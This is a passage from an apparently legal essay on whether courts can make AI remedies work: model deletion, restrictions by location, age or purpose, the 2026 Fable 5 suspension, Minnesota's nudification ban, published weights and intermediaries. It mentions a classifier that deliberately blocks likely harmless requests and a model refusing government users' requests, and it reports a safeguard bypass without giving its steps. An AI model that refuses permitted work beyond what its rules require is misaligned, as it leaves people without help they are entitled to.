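Supporters of deletion say it stops companies from profiting by breaking the law. A company that expects to keep its model can treat a fine as a business expense. In 2019, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data through YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented, partly because the fine did not address the extra value the data had given YouTube's prediction algorithm.

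Deleting a model also avoids the difficulty of setting damages or fines. Judges often struggle to put a price on a loss of privacy, and an agency may not know how large a fine would deter a very rich company. Deletion also ends harms that would continue if only the data were deleted, since a trained model can still repeat personal details or make guesses about people.

Wilf-Townsend accepts all of this but thinks the FTC's wording is dangerously broad. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires a developer to destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and Wilf-Townsend estimates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million, or 1 part in 11 million. If training on Shakespeare had been illegal, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy the whole model. The same would be true if OpenAI had unlawfully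 used a single 500-word blog post.

FTC officials call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up only the profit they made from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend points out that the deletion orders have no such limit. He also worries that in private lawsuits, a claimant with a weak case could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement unrelated to the harm.

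He would have judges first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. Otherwise, deletion might still be justified if the company broke the law knowingly or if the model will go on causing serious harm.

He compares the innocent cases to a landowner who accidentally builds a few inches over a boundary. Courts often award the neighbor money instead of ordering the building torn down if the intrusion is small, removing it would be very expensive, and the owner didn't know about it. The comparison fits a developer who unknowingly bought a dataset with a few stolen essays in it, but it doesn't help a company that knew it was using stolen books and hoped the model would be too valuable to destroy by the time anyone sued.

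Wilf-Townsend is less troubled by deletion in private cases where the model gets most of its value from the claimant's data, because the company can pay the claimant not to enforce the order. That may be fair between them, but the model stays in use, which doesn't help other people whose data is in it.

Deletion may also deter less than its supporters hope, because companies replace their models often. A company could use a model's outputs to train a successor and then hand over the old model for destruction. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that when a court in a copyright case finds that a company trained a model illegally, it should presume that any model derived mainly from that one is tainted too.

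The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the new model had an independent and lawful origin, by rebuilding it, or by proving that it had unlearned the material. The relearning experiments suggest that few developers could prove unlearning at present. The rule could also extend Wilf-Townsend's problem to more models, since a finding against one could endanger a family of later ones. Limiting the rule to models that derive mainly from the first would help, but courts would have to decide how much derivation is enough.

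### Remedies short of deletion

Wilf-Townsend wants judges to consider less drastic orders than deletion first, such as more fine-tuning, filters or unlearning. He admits that these may work only partly and that supervising them takes technical expertise. He thinks a judge might occasionally prefer deletion because it is easier to administer.

He also suggests a compulsory license, under which the company would pay the claimant each time the model produced something too similar to the protected work. The company could choose how to reduce such outputs, and the court could set the fee above the claimant's actual loss to give the company a stronger reason to reduce them. Somebody would have to count the outputs, though, and decide whether a verse that matches 80% of the original should trigger a payment. The idea suits song lyrics much better than dangerous medical advice, which a court wouldn't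 want to license.

A judge can also leave the existing model alone and restrict the next one. In 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings unlawfully and using them to train its voice recognition. The order let Amazon keep its existing models but barred it from creating or improving models with recordings it was required to delete. If a company is about to train a new model anyway, leaving out a well-defined set of documents adds little to the cost. Until the new model replaces the old one, a filter has to block the old model's restricted outputs.

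## Can a restriction be confined to one place, group or use?

In most cases, a restriction can be confined only roughly to one place, group or use. A provider can usually tell which country a user is in, and it knows which businesses it has contracts with. It guesses ages less reliably, and it has almost no way to tell a user's nationality or what they plan to do with an answer. Judges and agencies still issue orders limited in all these ways, partly because their authority is limited to a territory, while a hosted chatbot serves everyone from the same servers. A company that can't sort its users the way an order requires has to either break the order or restrict people it doesn't cover.

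### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all its customers to comply with an order about foreigners. The order came from the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, rather than from a court.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday night, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the latest model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat"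 without giving details.

Fable 5 was still online when the 90 minutes ran out. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and was narrower than the caller's demand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models and threatened financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under those terms, Americans could have kept using both models. But the narrower order still led to the shutdown the caller had demanded, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

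Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Nothing in an ordinary chat account reveals citizenship. A Canadian engineer in Seattle may have an American address, bank card and phone number, and an American student in Berlin may have German ones. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have asked for passports, but roughly half of Americans don't have one, and a driver's license usually doesn't prove citizenship. Business users are even harder to check, since the provider may know the company but not the individual employee.

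Export law may explain why the government drew the line at nationality. The government has not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under those rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need.

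Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds this basis plausible but sees a weakness. When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the provider's servers, so it is far from clear that anything has been exported. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but almost none of its customers. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

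Restricting access by nationality also fitted the danger badly, because a user's nationality made little difference to what the model would tell him. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a Russian one, and the directive would have let him keep trying while it shut out a British hospital's security team. This mismatch did not depend on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled a "cyber weapon". Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

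A change that applied to all users ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers everywhere therefore got back a slightly more restricted Fable 5, without having to prove their nationality.

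The models came back in stages:

- On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations.
- On June 30, it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On July 1, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own products, with the cloud companies that resell it to follow.

Anthropic already knew by name the organizations that got Mythos 5 back early, and a restriction is easiest to confine to a group when that group is a short list of approved customers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had not yet released that model to the public, so it could admit the partners one at a time without having to work out whom to remove. OpenAI complied under protest, Perez notes, and the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements.

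### Minnesota's ban and the Dutch order on Grok

One company says it confined a restriction to Minnesota. In May 2026, the state banned AI tools that "nudify" people. The ban covers images that show an intimate part that wasn't visible in the original photo and that look so real that a reasonable person would think the part belonged to the person pictured. The law took effect on August 1, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

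xAI says it responded by disabling the function in Grok for users in Minnesota, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. Its rules already prohibited people everywhere from nudifying real people, so the change in Minnesota was presumably one of enforcement. Nobody outside xAI appears to have tested the block. The company's one figure is that it moderated over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota users. If Grok used to stop 100 of every 1,000 such prompts and now stops 110 or so, its filter has become stricter. That doesn't tell anyone how many nude images still get through, or how many of the extra refusals were for beach photos.

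Even a perfect block on users in Minnesota would not protect Minnesotans from users in other states. A boy in Fargo, North Dakota, could upload a photo of a girl who goes to school across the river in Moorhead, Minnesota, and a filter based only on his location would not stop him. To protect her, xAI would have to know where she lives, which a photo doesn't show.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He didn't decide the constitutional question. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought that a company that feared irreparable harm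 would not have waited nearly three months to sue.

The block hurt xAI's case. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any financial harm was minor because xAI could adjust its tool. It cited xAI's own sworn statement, which described nudification as a feature the company could switch off selectively. By September, Grok had already changed in Minnesota, and the judge took that into account. A company that wants to stop a restriction therefore has a reason to tell the court that it can't sort its users, and a judge should ask for evidence of that claim.

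Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*). But on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, paused enforcement until it decides the case. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*). It is unclear whether xAI has since turned the function back on for Minnesotans.

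In Minnesota, legislators imposed the restriction and the courts only had to decide whether to suspend it, but the Amsterdam District Court imposed one itself. Its order against Grok bans both generating and distributing non-consensual nude images in the Netherlands. If xAI disables the image tool only for people there, someone in Antwerp can still make a nude image of a Dutch woman and post it on X, where her neighbors in Rotterdam can see it. The company would have to find the image and hide it from Dutch viewers, or stop Grok from making such images anywhere. A worldwide block would protect the woman best, but an order limited to the Netherlands doesn't require one. It is unclear how well xAI has complied.

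### Telling where a user is

Every request to a chatbot arrives with an IP address, the number the server uses to send its reply back. Commercial databases match blocks of these addresses to places. They are usually right about the country but less often about the state, because a phone company may connect a Minnesotan to the internet through Chicago. For a few dollars a month, a VPN lets anyone appear to be in another country by relaying their traffic through a computer there. A phone's location data is more precise, but users can refuse to share it. A billing address may not show where the user is, since a student's account may be billed to their parents' home.

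When another firm has built its chatbot on a provider's model, the provider may not see the user's IP address. Suppose a pharmacy chain passes on its customers' questions through a server in Virginia. To the provider, the questions appear to come from Virginia whether the customer is in Duluth or Dallas, so the pharmacy has to apply any location-based restriction itself or tell the provider what it knows about the customer's location.

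Courts have accepted imperfect location checks before. In 2000, a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users out of its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told him Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users by IP address, and close to 90% if it also asked visitors to declare their nationality. He considered this accurate enough to enforce the order. Some weeks later, Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the ruling was the reason.

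In 2019, the EU's highest court held that when Google has to remove a search result at someone's request, EU law doesn't require the company to remove it worldwide. But Google must prevent people in the EU from reaching the link, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Canada's Supreme Court had gone further in 2017 and upheld an order for Google to hide a company's websites from search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then barred anyone from enforcing that order in the United States.

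"Seriously discourage" is a sensible standard when the harm depends on how many people get round the block. Even if 5% of French bidders had still reached the auctions, Yahoo would have prevented most of the sales. The standard works much less well for nude images, since one boy with a VPN can make a picture of a classmate and send it to the whole school.

### Telling how old a user is

The easiest way to find out someone's age is to ask for a date of birth, but children lie about it. A company can also estimate age from how a person uses the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Someone who asks about algebra homework at 4 p.m. and uses a lot of slang is probably a teenager, but may be a young teacher. Software can estimate age from a selfie, though it can't reliably tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old. If a family shares one account, no single age will be right for everyone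 who uses it.

An official ID is the most accurate check, though a child can borrow one. The company or its contractor also has to handle copies of people's documents. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled age appeals.

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a large service. Take a chatbot with 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors, and a filter that is right about 95% of minors and 95% of adults (all invented figures):

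| | Total | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The filter misses 5,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults. Adults make up nearly a third of the people it restricts because there are nine times as many adults as minors. On a tax-advice chatbot where only 1% of users are minors, the same filter would restrict 49,500 adults and 9,500 minors, so about five out of six restricted users would be adults.

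As with the dosing filter, adjusting this filter reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, but the company can let wrongly restricted adults appeal by showing ID. If 80% of them did so successfully, 9,000 would still be restricted, including people who have no ID or don't trust a chatbot company with it. An order that says only "no minors" doesn't specify which mistake the company should prefer. Since the company risks contempt for the 5,000 minors it misses and usually faces no penalty for the 45,000 adults it wrongly restricts, it will tend to restrict too many adults.

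Combining two criteria lets more people get past a restriction. To restrict only minors in one state, as Florida wants for ChatGPT, a company has to identify both age and location correctly. If each check catches 95% of the people it should, and their errors are unrelated, the two together catch about 90%. Out of 100,000 minors in the state, 9,750 would get through.

### Telling who a user is and what she wants

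A company can recognize a particular person by a login, an email address, a phone number, a payment card or the technical details of a device. These catch someone who returns without trying to hide their identity, but a man whose account a court has suspended, like the alleged stalker's in San Francisco, can borrow a friend's phone. A chatbot company could check identity documents before opening an account, as banks do. But it would have to check everybody to exclude one person, and many people ask chatbots about things they wouldn't want attached to their name.

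Purpose is the hardest to establish, because a security engineer who wants to fix a program's flaws and a thief who wants to exploit them can both ask a model to find them in the same words. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report on Fable 5 and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She thinks models must be able to give defenders this kind of help.

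A company can ask users why they want information, but users can easily lie. It can also check the rest of the conversation, but a careful attacker will split the task into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic addressed this problem in Fable 5 with what it calls a "safety margin". Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any earlier model and accepted that it would frustrate users.

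Alternatively, a company can vet its customers instead of judging each question. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which it gave only to organizations it trusted. A hospital's security team can then ask about software flaws freely, but this is safe only if everyone on the team is honest and keeps their password secure. A judge who wants to allow a use only for professionals could similarly define the permitted group by license or employer, which a company can verify, rather than by a purpose such as "legitimate research", which it can't.

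### Who pays when a narrow order becomes a broad one

Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Because the company couldn't separate the users the directive covered from the rest, all of them lost access for nearly three weeks, including Americans whom the directive was never meant to restrict. The company's other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption. Anthropic also lost business, but unlike its customers, it took part in the talks that brought the model back.

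Users have little protection when a court does this. The claimant's security doesn't cover them, because they aren't parties to the case. They therefore depend on the judge to consider them when she weighs the public interest, and if she looks only at the text of the order, she will underestimate the harm. For example, if a court orders a company to exclude 100,000 minors and the company shuts down the service because it can't tell who they are, 900,000 adults lose the service too.

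So before signing the order, the judge should ask the company exactly whom it would cut off and how long it would need to cut off fewer people. She has reason to test the answer, because a company that earns little from a free chatbot may prefer closing it to building an age check, and one that opposes the order may hope that angry customers will help get it lifted. But the difficulty can also be real, as it was for Anthropic, which had less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown.

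Companies could prepare by collecting the information in advance. After the Fable 5 directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to evaluate whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order easier to obey, but they would also mean asking millions of people for their passports because of an order that may never come. Age checks raise the same objection, but the case for them is stronger because several states already want chatbots to treat children differently, and a company can often record that a user is over 18 without keeping the user's name.

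Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has introduced a bill requiring AI companies to keep the ability to throttle or shut off their most powerful models. He complains that the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". As written, the directive was a middle option because it restricted only foreigners, but it failed in practice because it depended on information Anthropic didn't have.

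Turning off one function for everyone is often a better temporary measure than barring some people from the whole system. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot can't recognize children, a judge could order the chain to stop it from answering dosing questions for all users until the chain has built an age check. Adults would have to read the label or phone a pharmacist for a few months, but they could still ask the chatbot about opening hours and side effects. A general chatbot that children use as a companion may have no single function to turn off. The judge would then have to decide whether the danger to children justifies closing it to adults as well in the meantime.

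## What if copies of the model are outside the company's control?

An order against the company that made a model usually doesn't stop copies that other people run. The company can stop giving out new copies and ask people to delete the old ones, but it can't delete those copies itself. To stop a copy, a court has to bind whoever runs it, or a business that person depends on, such as the site that hosts the file. This is easiest when the copy belongs to a known customer, and harder when anyone could have downloaded the model or changed it, or when the company is abroad and ignores the court.

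### Models on a customer's own machines

Some of the best evidence about customer-run models comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. The Pentagon said it feared, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

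Anthropic sued, and at a hearing in March its lawyer told Judge Rita Lin that the company couldn't stop, change or turn off a deployed model, or see how the military was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said the same under oath. He compared the model to a cake in a restaurant, because the chef can't change the recipe once the cake is on the table. In April, the company told an appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

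Lin's August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), draws on a declaration by Ramasamy to describe what happens after Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The model then stays as it is. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it. The government version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were only contract terms.

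The government offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account and backed away from its claim about a backdoor, even though it had as strong an interest in proving Anthropic's control as Anthropic had in playing it down. The finding covers models on military systems. Another provider could design its software differently, for instance by making the model stop when a license expires.

Anthropic can influence how the model behaves after delivery by training refusals into it beforehand. The appeals court relied on this when it ruled against Anthropic on September 25. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. This is consistent with Ramasamy's account. If a court orders a restriction before delivery, the company can train it in.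 After delivery, the company can only offer a new version, which the customer may not install.

Lin struck down the designation under one statute, and the appeals court upheld it, 2–1, under another. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, criticizes the majority for not requiring any hostile intent. That point matters for court orders because a provider that built in a remote off switch to obey judges would give the Pentagon what it said it feared. Banks and hospitals may not want their suppliers to have such a switch either.

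The provider can still tell the court who its customers are, notify them of the order and refuse to supply new versions. If the claimant also sues the customers, the court can then bind them directly. A customer can switch the model off but may need time to replace it. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though it had called the company an unacceptable threat. A judge may also be reluctant to interfere when the customer is the military. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation partly because it didn't want judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

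### Published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights has no customer list to give the court. In April 2024, Microsoft released a model called WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face and soon deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then, according to *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024), people had downloaded it and shared it again. Microsoft had used the Apache license, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the software, and it couldn't take that permission back.

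A recall can fail even if almost everyone complies. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, which leaves 500 copies. If each remaining owner independently has a 1% chance of posting the model again within a year, the chance that at least one of them will is over 99%.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that a license the company can withdraw would give it much legal power over these copies. A traditional open-source license gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. But Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because a court could see them as purely functional. If they are right, a user may not need the company's permission. The company could still argue that its terms are a contract, but a contract binds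 only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a friend never did. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms. Some had suspended accounts, but that doesn't stop people from running a copy on their own computers.

Gagnon and colleagues propose licenses that let a developer require an update, add restrictions or withdraw permission to use the model. They give the example of a model meant to prevent workplace accidents by analyzing how people walk. If the developer learned that others were using it for mass surveillance, it could ban that use and give everyone 30 days to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. Gagnon and colleagues concede that the notice probably wouldn't reach every user.

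Such a license would work best on established companies, which often check the licenses of the software they use and have lawyers concerned with compliance. It would do little to stop an anonymous user, and it may still depend on the copyright that Henderson and Lemley doubt exists. A statute can avoid that problem by creating the duty itself. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer must revoke a license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The licensee must then stop using the system, whether or not anyone owns a copyright in the weights.

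A court can also bind people who run a copy as a business. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used open image models to make fake nude pictures. Within a year, his office said ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. He didn't need any action from the companies that had made the models. But someone who makes the same pictures on a laptop at home has no website for an investigator to find.

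### Models made from other models

Anyone with a model's weights can make a new model by training the original further, averaging its weights with another model's, or adding an adapter, a small file that changes how the model behaves. They can also train a different model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. The provider can usually switch off the new model if a customer made it on the provider's servers, but may never learn about one made elsewhere.

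It isn't always clear which company a derived model comes from. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published models that it had made by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own model, R1. The weights started out as Meta's, but much of the new behavior came from DeepSeek. If a US court ordered Meta to withdraw Llama, Meta could take down its own files but not DeepSeek's. An order that covered only R1's weights would also miss these models, even though they were trained on R1's answers.

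A judge can word the order to cover anything "derived in whole or in part" from the original, as the FTC's deletion orders do. That bars the defendant from keeping a slightly altered copy, but it doesn't make defendants of other people who created their own versions. The claimant also has to prove where a suspect model came from. A checksum isn't enough, because it identifies only exact copies. An expert can compare the two models' weights, which often works if the suspect model was only lightly retrained. It doesn't work if the original was distilled into an unrelated model, whose weights may look nothing like the original's.

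The maker of a derived model can undo a court-ordered restriction. If Meta trained a model to refuse dosing questions and published it, a hobbyist could train the refusals away and post the result. The court would have to pursue each such hobbyist separately.

### Whom else a US injunction binds

Rule 65(d)(2) extends an injunction to people who know about it and act in concert with the defendant. It is meant to stop a defendant from using someone else to do what the court has forbidden. If a judge bars a company from distributing a model and the company asks a startup to post the file, both risk contempt. Someone who downloaded the model a year earlier and runs it for their own purposes generally doesn't risk contempt, even after reading about the order. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1930 patent case that a court can't "enjoin the world at large".

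The law is less settled for businesses that keep providing a service after they learn of an order. A family won an injunction against people who had defamed them on a complaints website, but the website's owner wouldn't remove the posts. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the injunction didn't bind him, because doing nothing didn't amount to helping the defendants. Five years later, a federal judge in New York ruled that an order against a pirate music site did bind CloudFlare, which was still providing the site with internet services after learning of the order. A claimant trying to bind a model-hosting site would cite the CloudFlare ruling, and the site would cite the Chicago one.

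The claimant could sue a website that hosts a copy of the model, but would need a legal claim against the website itself. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects websites from most claims over what other people post. In 2018, Yelp used it to defeat an order to remove a former client's reviews of a law firm. It is unclear whether courts would treat model weights the way they treat reviews. Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual-property claims, so a music publisher might have a better chance against a host than a patient who received bad medical advice.

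European and Canadian courts can more easily give orders to businesses that have done nothing wrong. EU law, for example, requires member states to let rights holders seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe copyright.

### A provider abroad that ignores the court

A foreign provider may have complete control over its model and refuse to obey the court. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, Anthropic had nothing to switch off.

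Clearview AI, an American company, sells a face-recognition tool built from photographs it collected online. In October 2022, the French privacy regulator fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting the data of people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. Clearview had two months to show that it had complied. It sent no evidence, and in 2023 the regulator imposed a further €5.2 million penalty. Other European regulators have fined Clearview too, but a fine is hard to collect from a company that has no offices or assets in the regulator's country.

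A US court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough dealings with the United States. If the company doesn't appear, the claimant can win by default, but a court in the company's home country may well refuse to enforce the injunction. The US court has much more influence over a company with an American subsidiary, an American bank account or many paying American customers. Otherwise, it has to look for businesses within its jurisdiction that the company depends on.

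### Orders against intermediaries

Each kind of intermediary can cut off something different.

| Intermediary | What it can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | Remove a file and exact copies of it | Earlier downloads, altered versions, other sites |
| Cloud company | Close the account of a customer who runs the model | Private machines, cloud companies abroad |
| App store | Remove an app in one country | Apps already on phones, the provider's website |
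| Search engine | Hide links | Links that people send each other |
| Internet provider | Block a website for its subscribers | VPNs, new web addresses |
| Payment firm | Stop the provider's income from cards | Free services, cryptocurrency |

Cloud companies matter most for very large models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each it takes up 671 gigabytes, more than 20 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most people who want to use R1 therefore have to rent machines or pay someone who has them. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs only about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run, so somebody has to tell them which account to close. Perez proposes an emergency power to order cloud companies to stop running a model.

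DeepSeek also shows the limits of removing an app from app stores. In January 2025, the Italian privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But ten days before the order, DeepSeek had published R1's weights for anyone to download. An Italian company could run R1 on its own server without sending DeepSeek any data, which would meet the regulator's privacy concern but wouldn't help a court that objected to R1's answers.

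Payment firms can pressure a site without a court's involvement. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, many of which people used to make sexual images. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models that users had reuploaded to Hugging Face.

### How far an order can reach

European courts have long limited the harm from pages they leave online by restricting what search engines show. In *Google Spain* (2014), a Spanish lawyer, Mario Costeja González, complained that a search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the sale of his property to recover debts. Spain's privacy regulator let the newspaper keep the notices because it had published them lawfully, but the EU's highest court held that Google could be required to stop showing them in searches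 for his name. The notices harmed him mostly by appearing when strangers looked him up, so hiding the links helped him even though the pages stayed up.

The same approach works less well for models. People who want a particular model usually know its name and can ask for a link on a forum. They also need to find it only once, because afterwards they have the file.

In the 2017 case *Equustek*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order against Google. Equustek, a small technology company, had accused a distributor called Datalink of relabeling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored the courts, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed more than 300 Datalink pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. The majority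 thought only a worldwide order would work, and pointed out that nobody had shown it would make Google break another country's law. The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong and that there was little evidence the order would work, since buyers could find Datalink through other search engines, links or email.

In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal, partly because countries disagree about how to balance privacy against the public's right to information. It left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in particular cases. The cases can be reconciled because selling products made with stolen trade secrets is unlawful in many countries, while Costeja González's right to have old notices hidden is not widely recognized. A worldwide order against a model that makes sexual images of children would have a good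 chance of cooperation abroad, but an order against a chatbot that criticizes a government would not, and should not.

Even a worldwide order depends on courts in other countries. The California judge who blocked the *Equustek* order in the United States relied on Section 230. Hugging Face is an American company, so it could ask for the same protection if a Canadian court ordered it to remove a model everywhere.

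### Is it enough to make copies harder to get?

These measures make a model harder to find and more expensive or difficult to use. Research on pirated films suggests that such obstacles can change what ordinary people do. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 didn't measurably increase the use of legal services, because users went to other pirate sites. Blocking 19 major sites the next year increased visits to legal streaming sites by about 12% among the affected users.

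A court probably has to act against many sources of copies at once, and it helps if people have a lawful alternative. Both are possible with chatbots. If every major host removed a model that imitates a novelist, most of its casual users would probably switch to another chatbot. A few enthusiasts would keep their copies, but most of the model's competition with the novelist would end.

Blocking works less well for models than for films in one respect. A block on a streaming site gets in the way every time someone tries to watch something, while a block on a model's download page doesn't affect people who already have the model. Courts therefore have little time to act. An order on the day of release might prevent most downloads, as the quick deletion of WizardLM 2 might have done if nobody had saved it. By the end of a year-long lawsuit, anyone determined will already have a copy.

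Even a few remaining copies of a model could enable some harms. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, reducing the number of users from 100,000 to 100 would help only if those who stopped using it included the people likely to try making the virus, and they have the strongest reason to keep a copy. Hiding the model would also make the remaining 100 users harder to monitor. The Civitai models reappeared on a large public site, where reporters could count them, but outsiders might not have noticed them on a private forum.

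Some old copies become less dangerous over time. Most people will abandon a withdrawn chatbot when a better one comes out, and companies will fix security flaws that the model could exploit. Instructions for making a biological virus don't go out of date in the same way. A judge who orders hosts to remove a model should ask what the remaining copies could do, as well as how many people would lose access. If a single copy could cause the harm she wants to prevent, the order needs to come before the company publishes the weights.

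## Can an order stop AI agents that are already at work?

A court can order a person or company to stop an AI agent, but telling the agent to stop may not end its work. Another program may restart it on a schedule, and the orders and messages it has already sent will still take effect. In 2026, a defendant in California learned that a court may treat what his agent did in the meantime as his own disobedience.

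Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl. It accused Brown of secretly building Signyl while still working for Capconvert, and of using Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's models. The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the order barred Brown and Signyl from "interacting with, using, disclosing, or making available" Capconvert's information. The ban also covered any bot or agent developed, trained or prompted with that information.

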